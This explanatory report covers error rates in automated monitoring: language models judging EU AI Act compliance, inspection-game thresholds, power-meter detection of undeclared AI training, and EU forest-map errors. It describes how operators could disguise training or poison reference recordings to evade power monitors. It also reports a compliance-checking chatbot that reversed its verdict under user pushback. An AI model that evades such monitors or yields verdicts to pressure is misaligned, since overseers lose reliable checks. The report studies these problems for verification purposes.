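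Alpha can be low even when experts mostly agree, because when scores cluster in a narrow range, random scoring would also produce a lot of agreement. Scores clustered this way in *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (2026), where five experts rated requirements that a tool had derived from the Act. Nearly all their scores were 4 or 5, and pairs of experts fell on the same side of the pass mark 91 to 93% of the time. The AIReg-Bench scores cover the whole scale, with 56 ones and 111 fives among 360, so clustering is unlikely to explain its alpha of 0.651.

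The team then gave ten language models the same excerpts and nearly the same instructions, and compared each model's score with the median of the three experts' scores. Their main measure was weighted kappa, which works like alpha but compares just two sets of scores. It weights each difference by its square, so a two-point difference counts four times as much as a one-point difference. The table shows five of the ten models.

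| Model | Weighted kappa | Same as median | Above median | Below median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | 60.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.849 | 57.5% | 16.7% | 25.8% |
| Grok 4 | 0.829 | 58.3% | 30.8% | 10.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.775 | 52.5% | 42.5% | 5.0% |
| o3 mini | 0.624 | 44.2% | 54.2% | 1.7% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored within one point of the median on all but 7 of the 120 excerpts. The weaker models mostly erred by scoring too high, which in a monitor would mean missing violations. o3 mini scored above the median in 54.2% of cases and almost never below it.

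When the team asked GPT-4o for "harsh but fair" scores, its average overscoring fell from 0.458 to 0.125 points, but its kappa also fell, from 0.775 to 0.722. Like moving an alarm threshold, the instruction made the model stricter but no better at telling good documents from bad ones. Withholding the text of the law lowered kappa more, to 0.654.

### A document scored 1, 5 and 5

Gemini's 0.863 and the experts' 0.651 measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that the model is better than the experts. Alpha compares individual experts with one another, including their idiosyncrasies, while the model only has to match the experts' median, which removes many of those idiosyncrasies. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "ground-truth illusion" for the habit of treating such a pooled score as the one correct answer.

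The most disputed excerpt in AIReg-Bench concerned a credit-scoring system and the article on risk management. Three experts scored it 1, 5 and 5, so the median is 5. Measured against that median, a model that answers 5 has made no error, while the expert who answered 1 is wrong by four points, the most the scale allows. If a stricter expert had replaced one of the two lenient ones and also given a 1, the median would be 1, and the model's answer for the same excerpt would be wrong by four points.

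We can make the comparison fairer by testing the experts in the same way as the model, comparing each expert's score with the median of the other two. When two experts score 5 and one scores 1, the dissenter is compared with two fives and misses by four points. Each of the others is compared with a 1 and a 5, whose median is 3, and misses by two. A model that answered 5 matches the median of all three scores, so it has an error of 0 and beats every expert, even though two of them gave the same answer. If the model is compared with the same pairs of scores as those two experts, it also misses by two and its lead over them disappears.

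He, Shan and colleagues ran this kind of check on ratings of software work. On disputed descriptions of why a programmer had changed some code, GPT-4's agreement with the median of the human raters was 0.63, while the human raters' agreement with one another was 0.40. A human compared with the median of the other raters reached 0.57, which was not significantly different from GPT-4's score. On disputed summaries of code, a human rater put in the model's place showed a similar apparent lead over the other humans. Across all items, the best models from the original studies scored below the human baseline, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 brought no consistent improvement. The same arithmetic applies to legal judgments, although judging law is a different task from judging code.

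AIReg-Bench includes one fair comparison between models and experts. On 60 excerpts, it tested whether a model's scores were closer to the other experts' scores than the scores of the expert it would replace were. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed for all three experts, GPT-5 and Grok 4 for two, and the other seven models for none. Gemini was therefore a good substitute for a member of this panel. That is useful to know, but the test counts a model as right only in the sense that it agreed with most of three readers.

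The median also doesn't show why the experts disagreed. If the dissenter noticed a missing safeguard that the other two overlooked, the dispute is about a fact that rereading the document would settle, and the median is wrong. But if all three saw the same facts and the dissenter read the article more strictly, only a court or regulator can say who was right.

### Newer models and an answer key with one author

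The models in AIReg-Bench are now old. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) reports a newer test, held as a challenge that summer. The researchers wrote 110 open questions about the AI Act, each with a checklist of points that a correct answer must contain. Five purpose-built assistants competed against three general systems, and another language model marked the answers. The four best systems satisfied the whole checklist on 89 to 90% of the questions. Two of these were specialist products and the other two were GPT-5.5 with a search tool. Only those two specialist products beat all the general systems overall, largely because their answers were shorter and their citations more precise. On correctness alone, they were about level with GPT-5.5.

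A checklist avoids having to average experts who disagree, but it relies on very few of them. One author wrote the answers and a second reviewed them. The most frequently failed question asked whether a system that only structures or deduplicates information for a use on the Act's high-risk list is itself high-risk. The checklist required a clear "no". Each of the eight systems answered twice, the marking model judged every answer three times, and 45 of the 48 judgements were fails. Even the winning system lost the point for answering "Not necessarily." Virgolin and colleagues concede that this may partly reflect the annotator's preference. "Not necessarily" looks like the better answer, because a sample conversation in their own test materials explains that a system doing a narrow procedural task can escape the high-risk label, except when it profiles people.

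A human reviewer checked 50 of the marking model's decisions and agreed with every one. This shows that the model applied the checklist faithfully, but not that the checklist was correct. The test also uses the law as it stood on 1 May 2026, and amendments with new deadlines and prohibitions took effect on 27 July, so an assistant could lose marks for giving an up-to-date answer.

Consistency has probably improved. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 publicly available tools. One chatbot running on GPT-4o wrongly classified a system as prohibited, but correctly classified the same system as high-risk when running on GPT-5. In one exchange, a checker changed its verdict after the user objected, which suggests that a persistent developer might be able to get a pass by arguing. In the newer challenge, a scripted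 user told every assistant at the end of a long conversation that its answer was probably wrong, and the four leading systems lost between 0.3 and 4.3 percentage points.

### Designing a better test

One way to avoid disputed judgements is to replace the broad standard with narrow rules that a machine can measure. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, turned parts of the AI Act into 43 pass-or-fail checks. For "appropriate" robustness, a system has to resist at least a share *T* of test attacks, where

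*T* = max(*F*, *B* − *d*).

*B* is the robustness the developer claimed in its own documents, *d* is the largest acceptable drop from that claim, and *F* is a floor based on the state of the art. If a developer claims 95%, with an allowed drop of 3 points and a floor of 90%, the system has to reach 92%. The software records all three numbers and their sources, so anyone who disagrees can see which one to challenge. On two commercial systems, the checks found all 12 problems that a manual audit had found. Paul and Nandy report hours for only one of the systems, where the work took 18 hours instead of 72. Two systems are a small sample, though, and they acknowledge that their "failures" depend on their own reading of the Act.

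The main argument against narrow rules is that they encourage formal compliance, which satisfies the test without serving its purpose. A Brazilian farmer who clears 4.9 hectares of the Cerrado stays off the government's list. Under the robustness formula, a developer who claims only 85% faces a threshold of 90% rather than 92%, so developers can get an easier test by claiming less unless the floor is high. One of the two audited systems, which wrote marketing copy, would have passed a rule that counted only openly harmful text, because its safety filter blocked 99.2% of such text. But the filter let through 34% of claims designed to be technically true and misleading.

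Narrow rules can also flag conduct that the law allows. Tao and colleagues describe a questionnaire that labels any "real-time biometric identification" as prohibited, although the ban concerns its use by law enforcement. A private company that uses it has to accept the wrong label or give a false answer. Broad standards can still be met on paper alone if the assessor sees only documents. Marino and colleagues warn that developers could tailor their documents to get a favourable assessment from a model. Narrow rules therefore work best where what they measure is closely tied to the harm and hard to fake.

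When a standard has to stay broad, a published scoring guide can reduce disagreement. The AIReg-Bench experts had a training session, but their scale ran only from "very low" to "very high" probability and did not specify which facts separated a 2 from a 3. In tests by He, Nadeem and colleagues, both rewriting ambiguous rules and prescribing a method of interpretation made a panel of AI judges more consistent across 5,000 scenarios, although consistent judges can still all be wrong. A guide also shifts the argument to who writes it, but the parties can have that argument before anyone is accused.

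Another possibility is to report a range. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) proposes letting raters mark every answer they consider reasonable instead of choosing one. In its experiment on toxic comments, the usual way of choosing a rating model picked one that performed 34% worse than the best choice under the proposed method. For the credit-scoring document, "1 to 5, with two of three readers at 5" would reflect the readers' judgments more accurately than "5". But a bank or a treaty commission eventually has to act or not act, and somebody else would still have to decide which the range justifies.

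A person should probably judge at least the cases on which experts would split, but it is hard to find those cases without paying several experts to read everything. AIReg-Bench allowed about 20 minutes per reading, or an hour for three readers. The experts could flag excerpts they found difficult, but few did, so asking people which cases are hard does not seem to work well. Sending people only the cases on which several models disagree would be cheaper, but models can share faults. GPT-4o and Grok 3 mini agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.92, far more closely than either agreed with the experts, and both scored above the median in 42.5% of cases. A monitoring body that relied on their agreement would miss many of their shared errors, so it would also need people to read a random sample of the documents on which the models agree.

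## Setting the alarm threshold and counting false alarms

Any alarm threshold, like Brazil's hectare limits, trades false alarms against missed violations. To choose one sensibly, the monitoring body needs to know how much evidence of a violation an alarm would provide at each threshold, and how the parties it monitors will react to the choice.

### What an alarm is worth

Anyone who receives an alarm wants to know how likely it is to be right. That probability is the predictive value. If *d* is the detection rate, *f* the false-alarm rate and *p* the base rate, then

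predictive value = *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

The numerator is the share of all parties that violate and trigger an alarm, and the denominator adds the share that comply but trigger one. For the 1,000 invented farms, *d* = 0.8, *f* = 0.1 and *p* = 0.05, which gives 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.095), or about 30%. This matches the 40 correct alarms out of 135.

The ratio *d*/*f* measures how strong the evidence from an alarm is. For the farms it is 8, so an alarm multiplies the odds of a violation by eight, from 1:19 to 8:19. The monitoring system determines this ratio but not the starting odds. The political scientist O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, applied this to American arguments over whether the Soviet Union was keeping its treaties. Two analysts could reason correctly from the same intelligence and still disagree, because one who had always distrusted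 Moscow would need much less evidence to conclude that it was cheating than one who thought it wanted to keep the treaty.

Lowering the threshold raises *d* and *f* together, but governments have sometimes quoted only *d*. In 1979 the US defense secretary, Harold Brown, described a scale on which the intelligence agencies had "high confidence" in verification if it would detect a violation at least 90% of the time. O'Neill objects that anybody can get a perfect score on this scale by declaring a violation however weak the evidence. A system is better in his sense only if it lets its user catch more violators and accuse fewer innocent parties at the same time. Moving the threshold can't do both, so a better system needs a better instrument or more data.

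The makers of some forest maps accept extra false alarms to miss less forest. Weighing the two errors this way treats *p* as fixed, like the share of patients who have a disease, but states and companies can change their behaviour when they learn how closely somebody is watching.

### Why the best threshold depends on the other side

Game theorists have studied this problem since the early 1960s, when the US arms control agency commissioned the first serious work on it. An inspection game is a mathematical model of an inspector and a party that may break a rule if it expects to profit. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) begins with ticket checks on Munich's public transport. In 1997 the city treasurer complained that the inspectors collected only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus replies that if the inspectors checked everybody, everybody would pay and there would be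 no fines. With a fare of €3 and a fine of €60, for example, checking one passenger in 20 makes cheating cost as much on average as paying. The number of people caught is therefore a poor measure of whether the checks work.

In *Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001), Canty, Rothenstein and Avenhaus apply the same standard to treaties. They treat deterrence as the main purpose of verification, and say that inspections deter a party when it expects to gain less from violating than from complying.

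False alarms complicate this, because they make compliance cost something. Suppose that a state gains *G* from a violation that nobody detects, loses *S* if it is caught, and loses *C* each time it complies and the system raises an alarm anyway. *C* might include the disruption of an inspection and some damage to cooperation between the two sides. The state does better by complying if

−*fC* > (1 − *d*)*G* − *dS*,

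or, rearranged, if

*d* > (*G* + *fC*) / (*G* + *S*).

The hypothetical figures below show what a violator could expect at three thresholds, with *G* = 3 and *C* = 1. At those thresholds, a compliant state expects to lose 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 to false alarms.

| Threshold | False-alarm rate | Detection rate | Expected result of violating if *S* = 2 | Expected result of violating if *S* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
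| High | 0.1% | 40% | +1.0 | +1.4 |
| Middle | 1% | 70% | −0.5 | +0.2 |
| Low | 10% | 95% | −1.75 | −0.8 |

When the penalty is 2, the middle threshold is enough. A lower one would produce ten times as many false alarms without deterring anyone else. When the penalty is 1, a state would gain by violating at the middle threshold, so the monitoring body has to use the low one and accept the extra false alarms. The instrument is the same in both cases, but the best threshold is lower when the penalty is smaller because the other side has less to fear from getting caught.

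Avenhaus finds that the same answer holds in general. The inspector should choose the lowest false-alarm rate at which violating stops being profitable, and should announce it in advance. Otherwise the inspector will be tempted to stop checking, because checking a state that is certain to comply can only produce false alarms. But without checks, the state has a reason to cheat. A credible promise to keep checking deters the state even when the inspector expects it to comply. Automation should make that promise easier to keep, since an automated monitor runs whether or not anyone expects to find a violation. However, once the threshold is announced, a state that wants to cheat also knows which score to stay under.

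More inspections do not always deter violations. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) gives an example from a model that Avenhaus developed with Canty, in which a violator profits until the violation is detected. Each inspection has a 20% chance of catching a violation under way and a 5% chance of raising a false alarm, which reduces a compliant operator's payoff by 10. Every extra inspection therefore lowers the expected payoff from complying by 0.5. With the gains and penalties in the example, no number of inspections makes compliance the better choice. More accurate inspections, or a smaller loss from each false alarm, might make it so.

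O'Neill adds that a better monitor can make each alarm less convincing. Suppose that a system with *d* = 50% and *f* = 1% watches parties of whom 10% are violating. Its alarms are right about 85% of the time. The monitoring body then installs a system with *d* = 90% and *f* = 0.5%, and most violators stop, leaving only 0.5% of parties in violation. The new system is better on both measures, but its alarms are right only 47% of the time because violations are so much rarer. O'Neill was answering Reagan administration officials who wanted verification to leave as little ambiguity as possible, which his argument implies was the wrong goal.

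These models are better at showing how the choices depend on one another than at making numerical predictions, and O'Neill says his model is not meant for them. Nobody can look up what a secret weapons programme is worth to a government. But the two rates can be measured, and several studies in 2026 tried to measure them for a new kind of monitor.

### Finding AI training in a power meter

An agreement that limited large AI training runs, or required them to be declared, would need a way to detect undeclared ones. One proposal is to put a meter on a data centre's power supply, outside the operator's control. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) reviewed 20 technical methods of this general kind and reported that no published study had measured how often power monitoring would mistake other work for training. Ansari wrote that regulators would need those error rates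 before they could base decisions on the method.

*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, September 2026) reports 930 five-second recordings from a current probe clamped around the supply cable of a single Nvidia H200 chip. A classifier could tell training, other AI work and non-AI computing apart with 97% accuracy, even for AI models absent from its training data. However, 55% of the recordings were of training. In a data centre that mostly answers users' questions, that share would be much lower, so errors on innocent work would make up a much larger share of the alarms.

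In October, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) addressed the harder problem of detecting training from a meter on a whole building. Training a large model consists of a huge number of nearly identical steps. In each step, the chips calculate at high power, then draw less while they exchange results. Thousands of chips do this together about once a second, so the whole facility's power draw rises and falls with them. Inference, the work of answering users' requests, has no such regular cycle because requests keep joining and leaving the batch that the chips are processing.

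The beat is not perfectly steady. Every step waits for the slowest chip, so an overheating processor or a congested cable can slow the whole run for seconds or hours. A test that looks for one fixed frequency caught 98% of simulated runs with a steady beat but only 23% when the beat wandered by 0.4 cycles per second. Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy that can follow a wandering signal. It works in four steps:

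1. Divide five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each.
2. In each frame, measure how far each of 23 frequencies stands out from the rest.
3. Find the path through the frames, one frequency per frame, that has the highest total after subtracting a penalty for every jump between frequencies.
4. Divide that total by the number of frames to get the score.

A real beat produces a strong path with few jumps. Random fluctuations also produce strong points, but these are scattered, so the penalties for jumping between them cancel the gain. In one example of simulated inference, the best path scored 0.73, below the threshold of about 0.91.

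Kimpson and colleagues simulated data centres doing only permitted work and set the threshold at the score that 1% of the five-minute windows exceeded. They therefore chose the 1% false-alarm rate and measured the detection rate that resulted. At that threshold, the method caught between 96% and 100% of windows containing undisguised training, depending on how much the beat wandered. An ordinary meter is enough if it takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. Averaging over a full second smoothed away much of the beat and cut detection to 32%.

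If a meter checks compliance in five-minute windows, it makes 288 checks a day. At a false-alarm rate of 1% per window, a meter on a fully compliant data centre would raise about 2.9 false alarms a day, or more than 1,000 a year. With 100 such meters, the monitoring body would have to explain about 288 false alarms every day, and its inspectors would presumably soon stop taking alarms seriously.

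### Adding up the evidence over a day

Frontier training runs last for days or months, so the monitoring body can combine the results of many five-minute windows before deciding whether to accuse an operator. If it accused an operator whenever any window in a day crossed the threshold, and the windows were independent, it would accuse about 94% of compliant operators every day. It could count alarms instead, since a compliant operator would average 2.9 a day and would be very unlikely to reach 30 by chance. But a simple count works only if the monitoring body fixes the observation time in advance. If it can keep looking until the count seems high enough, it is more likely to accuse a compliant operator.

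Kimpson and colleagues use a running total that avoids this problem. It starts at 1. For each window, they calculate *q*, roughly the share of compliant windows that score at least as high, by comparing the window with 5,000 simulated ones. They then multiply the total by

1 / (2√*q*)

and raise an alarm if it passes 1,000. A window with a score that only 1% of compliant windows reach has *q* = 0.01 and multiplies the total by 5. Five of these in a row bring it to 3,125, so the alarm would come within 25 minutes. A middling window has *q* = 0.5 and multiplies the total by 0.71. After one fluke at *q* = 0.01 and an hour of middling windows, the total would be below 0.1.

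The rule works because the multiplier averages 1 over compliant windows. The total then behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game, where someone who starts with one coin has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever holding 1,000. The false-alarm rate should therefore stay at or below 0.1% however long the monitoring body watches. Simulating 2,000 compliant days produced three false alarms, a rate of 0.15%. With so few events, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.44%.

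An operator might disguise its training to avoid detection. Kimpson and colleagues tested eight kinds of disguise, assuming that the operator knew the method and its threshold. Only one kind hid training in a large share of windows, reaching 73% in its strongest form. Over a full day, the running total still caught 87% of the disguised runs. Watching for longer would have caught hardly any of the rest, because their windows did not raise the total on average. In a small experiment, a model trained with this disguise needed 93% more computation to reach the same quality. In an inspection game, extra computation like this reduces *G*, the gain from an undetected violation, and so lowers the detection rate that deterrence requires. Whether the increase would be as large for a frontier model is unknown.

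Detection speed may matter as much as the final detection rate. Canty, Rothenstein and Avenhaus model inspections with a "critical time", the longest delay in detection that an agreement can tolerate. For a training run, the relevant detection rate would be 87% if the critical time were a day and 44% if it were an hour.

The table shows how often an alarm would be right, assuming the 87% detection rate. The columns use the intended false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the top of the plausible range, and 1% for comparison.

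| Share of runs that are violations | *f* = 0.1% | *f* = 0.44% | *f* = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 99% | 96% | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 67% | 47% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 47% | 17% | 8% |

At the intended rate, an alarm is right about 90% of the time if 1 run in 100 is a violation, but only about 47% of the time if 1 in 1,000 is. Rival governments would probably disagree about which figure is closer. A government that suspects its rival of frequent cheating could regard an alarm as nearly conclusive, while the accused could say it is as likely to be wrong as right, and both could cite the same published error rates. The accumulated evidence has a ratio *d*/*f* of 870, compared with at most 100 for a single window, so it narrows the disagreement a good deal but doesn't remove it.

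### Innocent work that looks like training

All these rates assume that permitted work resembles the simulated inference. The meter detects a regular rhythm, and training is not the only thing that produces one. Kimpson and colleagues list several innocent causes:

- a program unrelated to AI that repeats the same calculation in a similar cycle
- requests for inference that arrive at regular intervals
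- a chip's own power controller, which on one real chip produced a slow oscillation whenever the load varied
- servers that do nothing but read users' prompts under constant demand
- large batches of AI work run offline, such as bulk evaluations of a model

They simulated the first three and gave them to three classifiers that could perfectly separate training from ordinary inference. Each classifier labelled every trace of all three as training. They did not simulate the last two, but think these may have a similar cycle.

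Collecting more evidence makes this problem worse. A chance fluctuation fades from the running total after a few ordinary windows, but a data centre that runs bulk evaluations all day might produce a high score in every window, so its total would keep climbing. If 1% of compliant data centres had such a routine, the overall false-alarm rate would rise from 0.1% to about 1.1%. If 1 run in 100 were a violation, the share of alarms that were correct would then fall from 90% to about 44%. The 0.1% figure also assumes that scores in successive compliant windows are independent, which seems doubtful for a building that does similar work every day.

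Gravitational-wave astronomers keep lists of the vibrations their own instruments produce, and discard any signal that matches one. A monitoring body could keep a similar list for each data centre. Inspectors would need access to the hardware to compile it, and a cheat who obtained the list would learn what the monitor ignores.

The agreement might also allow small training runs and forbid only large ones. Small runs also produce a beat, and the meter's readings don't show which job a beat comes from or how large that job is. The operator could then accept everything the meter recorded and still deny breaking the rule.

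### False alarms on a real chip

The October results come entirely from simulations, partly because measurements from whole data centres are proprietary. In November, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reported a test on a real H200 chip, with 23.4 hours of recordings. This monitor checks that the chip is doing what its operator declared, rather than looking for training. Inspectors record the declared work in advance, and the monitor raises an alarm if the current stops resembling the recordings. The permitted activities were generating answers, reading prompts and sitting idle.

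The monitor scored overlapping five-second windows and raised an alarm when three of five consecutive windows crossed the threshold. It detected all 188 complete episodes of training hidden among the declared work on the test day, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

That last figure should be read with caution because the chip was idle for about 8.35 of the 8.8 hours. It generated answers for only 28.5 minutes and read no prompts in that time. There were no false alarms while it was generating answers, but half an hour is too short a period to establish a daily rate. Kimpson calculates that the true rate during generation could be as high as 6.3 an hour, or about 150 a day. The rate for idle time is better established, but idle chips are of the least interest for monitoring.

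The gap Ansari identified has begun to close. Published false-alarm rates now exist for a whole data centre, from a simulation, and for a real chip, from a short test. A government could not use either rate to work out how often a meter on a working data centre would be wrong. Kimpson and colleagues say that a study of many chips with an external meter is planned, but that the equipment is not yet available.

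The November study also shows that false alarms depend heavily on the reference data. When the reference contained only recordings of the chip generating answers, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. These were false alarms, since idling was a declared activity that was missing from the recordings. A company that serves dozens of models would have to declare and record every kind of work it does. It might also have to repeat the recordings, because in a smaller test, a monitor using a reference taken from a few minutes on one day flagged 29% of the same activity on other days.

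Constant alarms at least show that something is wrong. In another version, Kimpson left idle time out of the recordings used to teach the monitor what permitted work looks like, but included it in the separate recordings used to set the threshold. The monitor gave idle time high scores because it had not been trained on it, and this pushed the threshold above the scores of hidden training. The monitor missed all 188 episodes of hidden training and raised no false alarms, so Kimpson warns that a lack of alarms is no evidence that a monitor works. Hidden training that got into the reference recordings could have a similar effect, which is why he wants inspectors to witness the recordings.

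One safeguard is to run known training occasionally and check that the monitor flags it. The working monitor flagged all of this training, and the blinded one flagged 0.17%. The test has to resemble what a cheat would do, because some changes to the reference hid disguised training while the monitor still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training.

Kimpson also tried two classifiers built to Gargiulo and Kulp's recipe, and the one that caught more disguised runs also raised more false alarms. The first was trained only on undisguised work. It missed one of three disguised runs but flagged just 2.4% of the windows in which the chip was reading prompts. The second was also trained on examples of disguise. It caught all three runs but flagged every window of prompt reading as training. An operator with a lot of prompts to read would have faced constant false alarms.

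A classifier's alarm means that the work resembles training, while an alarm from Kimpson's monitor means only that the chip did something its operator had not declared. The score does not show what it was. When the chip ran undeclared work unrelated to AI, the monitor was in alarm almost all the time, which was correct under a rule that requires operators to declare everything. Kimpson compares such an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which obliges inspectors to investigate but does not establish a violation. The operator may have made a mistake or had a good reason to change its plans.

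## Finding out who bears the errors: the EU's forest maps

A false-alarm rate is an average, and the errors may fall mostly on a few groups. For example, the forest map that the European Union made for its deforestation rules labels about 91% of land correctly, but an early version labelled almost two-thirds of one kind of farmland in Indonesia as forest. That error would make the farmers there look as if they had recently cleared forest.

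### What the regulation requires

The EU Deforestation Regulation covers cattle, cocoa, coffee, palm oil, soy, wood and rubber, along with many products made from them. Companies may sell these goods in the EU only if the producers obeyed local law and nobody turned forest into farmland to produce them after 31 December 2020. Earlier clearing doesn't count. (Wood has an extra rule about forest degradation.)

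The first company to put the goods on the EU market, usually an importer, must file a statement with the coordinates of every plot the goods came from. One point is enough for a plot under four hectares, but a larger plot needs an outline, according to Freitas Beyer, Köthke and Lippe's *Assessing the Suitability of Available Global Forest Maps as Reference Tools* (2025). Authorities in the member states then check the statements.

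EU lawmakers have postponed the rules twice. They are now due to apply to most companies from 30 December 2026 and to most of the smallest from 30 June 2027. The European Commission's *Simplification review on the Regulation (EU) 2023/1115* (2026), published in May, proposes no further change to the main legal text, and Euronews' *EU deforestation law faces enforcement test before kicking-in* (2026) still gave the December date at the end of October. The Commission did adopt amendments to the product list in July, as EUbusiness' *Brussels adopts implementation measures for EU's Deforestation Regulation* (2026) reports. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, these would add soluble coffee and some palm oil derivatives from 30 December 2027, after a two-month review by the Parliament and the Council.

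### How a map becomes a suspicion

The regulation defines forest as land of more than half a hectare with trees taller than five metres and a canopy covering more than 10% of the ground, or with trees that could reach those thresholds. Land used mainly for agriculture, including agroforestry (growing crops among or beneath trees), is not forest, however many trees stand on it.

Suppose a family planted cocoa under tall shade trees in 1995 and sells the beans to a European importer in 2027. The importer or an authority checks the plot against a map of the world's forests as they stood in 2020. If the map labels the plot as forest, the plot appears to have been converted after the cut-off date, because it is farmland now. An error in the 2020 map is therefore enough to put the family under suspicion, even if nobody has detected any clearing.

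Satellite images showing that no trees have fallen since 2020 would help the family but wouldn't settle the matter, because a farmer who plants coffee under an existing canopy has also turned forest into farmland. *Beyond imperfect maps* (van Noordwijk, Dewi and colleagues, 2025) points out that the answer depends on when the farming began, which tree cover alone can't show.

The EU's own map comes from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, and shows the world's forests in squares 10 metres wide. Google Earth Engine's *EC JRC global map of forest cover 2020, V3* describes how the Centre built the third and latest version:

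1. It combined existing maps of trees and mangroves to find all the land that might be forest. It also used records of past tree loss to include land that was only temporarily bare, for example after logging or a natural disaster.
2. It removed land that was not forest under the regulation, using yes-or-no rules and other datasets on tree height, deforestation, cropland, agroforestry and other uses.

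This method maps tree cover and then removes farmland, so a farm under trees stays classed as forest unless another dataset already identifies it as a farm. According to van Noordwijk and colleagues, the Centre removed recognisable tree crops such as oil palm from the second version, but not other kinds of farming under trees.

### What 91% accuracy means for a farm

Colditz, Verhegghen and colleagues (2025) tested the second version in *Accuracy Assessment of the Global Forest Cover Map for the Year 2020*. Experts judged whether each of 21,752 sample locations was forest. The map's overall accuracy was 91%. Of the area it showed as forest, 18% was not forest (the "commission error"), and it missed 8% of the actual forest (the "omission error").

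The table below applies these rates to 1,000 equal patches of land. *Comparing National Forest maps and JRC Global Forest Cover map* (Bourgoin, Verhegghen and colleagues, 2025) reports that this version of the map shows 4,549 million hectares of forest, which is about 35% of the world's land, or 350 of the patches.

| | Forest on the map | Not forest on the map | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really forest | 287 | 25 | 312 |
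| Really not forest | 63 | 625 | 688 |
| Total | 350 | 650 | 1,000 |

The map labels 912 of the 1,000 patches correctly, which is the 91% figure. The commission error is the share of mapped forest that is not forest, 63 patches out of 350. The omission error is the share of real forest that the map misses, 25 patches out of 312. A different figure matters to someone who was already farming in 2020, the share of non-forest land that the map labels as forest. In the table, that is 63 patches out of 688, or about 9%.

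Even 9% would be the right false-alarm rate only if farms were spread evenly across all the land without forest. The 688 patches include deserts and open wheat fields, which are hard to mistake for forest and where nobody grows cocoa, so a cocoa farmer needs to know how often the map is wrong about cocoa farms in particular.

The more plots a shipment comes from, the more likely it is to contain an error. Van Noordwijk and colleagues calculate that if each plot has an 85% chance of a correct label, and the errors are independent, a shipment from ten plots has an 80.3% chance (1 − 0.85¹⁰) of containing at least one error. One statement can list up to 1,000 plots, and a single recently deforested plot makes the whole shipment unacceptable. Importers of bulk goods may also declare more plots than they bought from, which increases the chance of a false alarm. In practice, errors are not independent,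 because neighbouring farms under similar trees tend to get the same wrong label. Some shipments will therefore contain no errors, while those from an affected valley will have problems every year.

The Centre's map wrongly adds forest more often than it misses it. This reflects a preference between the two errors. If the map misses real forest, somebody can clear it and sell the crop without raising an alarm. According to van Noordwijk and colleagues, the accuracy report treated letting in such goods as a worse error than wrongly suspecting a compliant farm. That is reasonable for a first screening if somebody then checks the alarms, but otherwise compliant farmers bear the consequences of the false ones.

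### Crops that look like forest

Colditz and colleagues found clusters of errors in open, dry forests, such as those in eastern Brazil and central Australia. But their sample averages about one location per 600,000 hectares of land, far too sparse to give an error rate for shaded coffee in one district. Other researchers have studied particular crops.

Van Noordwijk and colleagues laid the first version of the EU map over a 2010 land-use map of Indonesia that marked agroforests separately and drew on extensive fieldwork. They measured how much of each kind of farmland the EU map showed as forest.

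| Land use in 2010 | Million hectares | Share labelled as forest for 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Rubber agroforest | 8.6 | 65% |
| Other agroforest, including coffee and cocoa | 3.1 | 59% |
| Rubber plantation | 17.1 | 50% |
| Other tree-crop plantation, including oil palm | 15.2 | 18% |
| All tree crops | 44.0 | 43% |

The share is 63% for the two kinds of agroforest together. But all these tree crops make up only 15.9% of the forest that the EU map shows in Indonesia. A mapmaker who saw only that figure might think Indonesia was doing slightly better than the world average of 18%.

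The comparison is limited because the two maps show the land a decade apart and nobody revisited the places where they differ. Some agroforests may have grown back into forest after their owners abandoned them. The Centre has also replaced the version tested. But abandonment would have to be extremely common to explain a rate of 63%, and research in other countries supports the same conclusion.

Gallemore, Berecha and colleagues (2025) used locations checked on the ground in coffee-growing regions of Ethiopia and Tanzania to measure how often five global land-cover datasets labelled coffee as forest. Their *Avoiding Access Inequity Due to Classification Errors in Zero-deforestation Value Chains* reports high error rates in some areas, particularly for shade-grown coffee. Melvin Lippe, of Germany's Thünen Institute of Forestry, told the environmental news site Mongabay about early results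 from 600 coffee plots in Mexico, of one to five hectares each. The maps suggested that three-quarters broke the rules, although many had been there for decades. Fresh Cup's *Faulty Maps May Hurt Farmers as Importers Work to Comply* cites research finding that an EU map classed more than half of the coffee-growing areas in Colombia, China, Guatemala and Mexico as forest.

Switching to another global map may not help much. Freitas Beyer, Köthke and Lippe reviewed 21 of them and found only two that met all their criteria for date, resolution and definition of forest. Most overestimated forest. Because the regulation doesn't prescribe a map, an importer could check a plot against one map and find it compliant, then face an authority that uses another.

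Farm size also affects the errors. About 90% of the world's coffee comes from smallholders with plots of less than four hectares, according to the European Forest Institute's *Insights from EUDR preparedness exercise in the coffee sector* (2026). Most of these plots need only one geolocation point, so the result can depend on whether that point is correctly placed. In the Institute's exercise, some points were on farmhouses instead of coffee plots. Van Noordwijk and colleagues add that the EU map is less accurate where small patches of forest and farmland mix.

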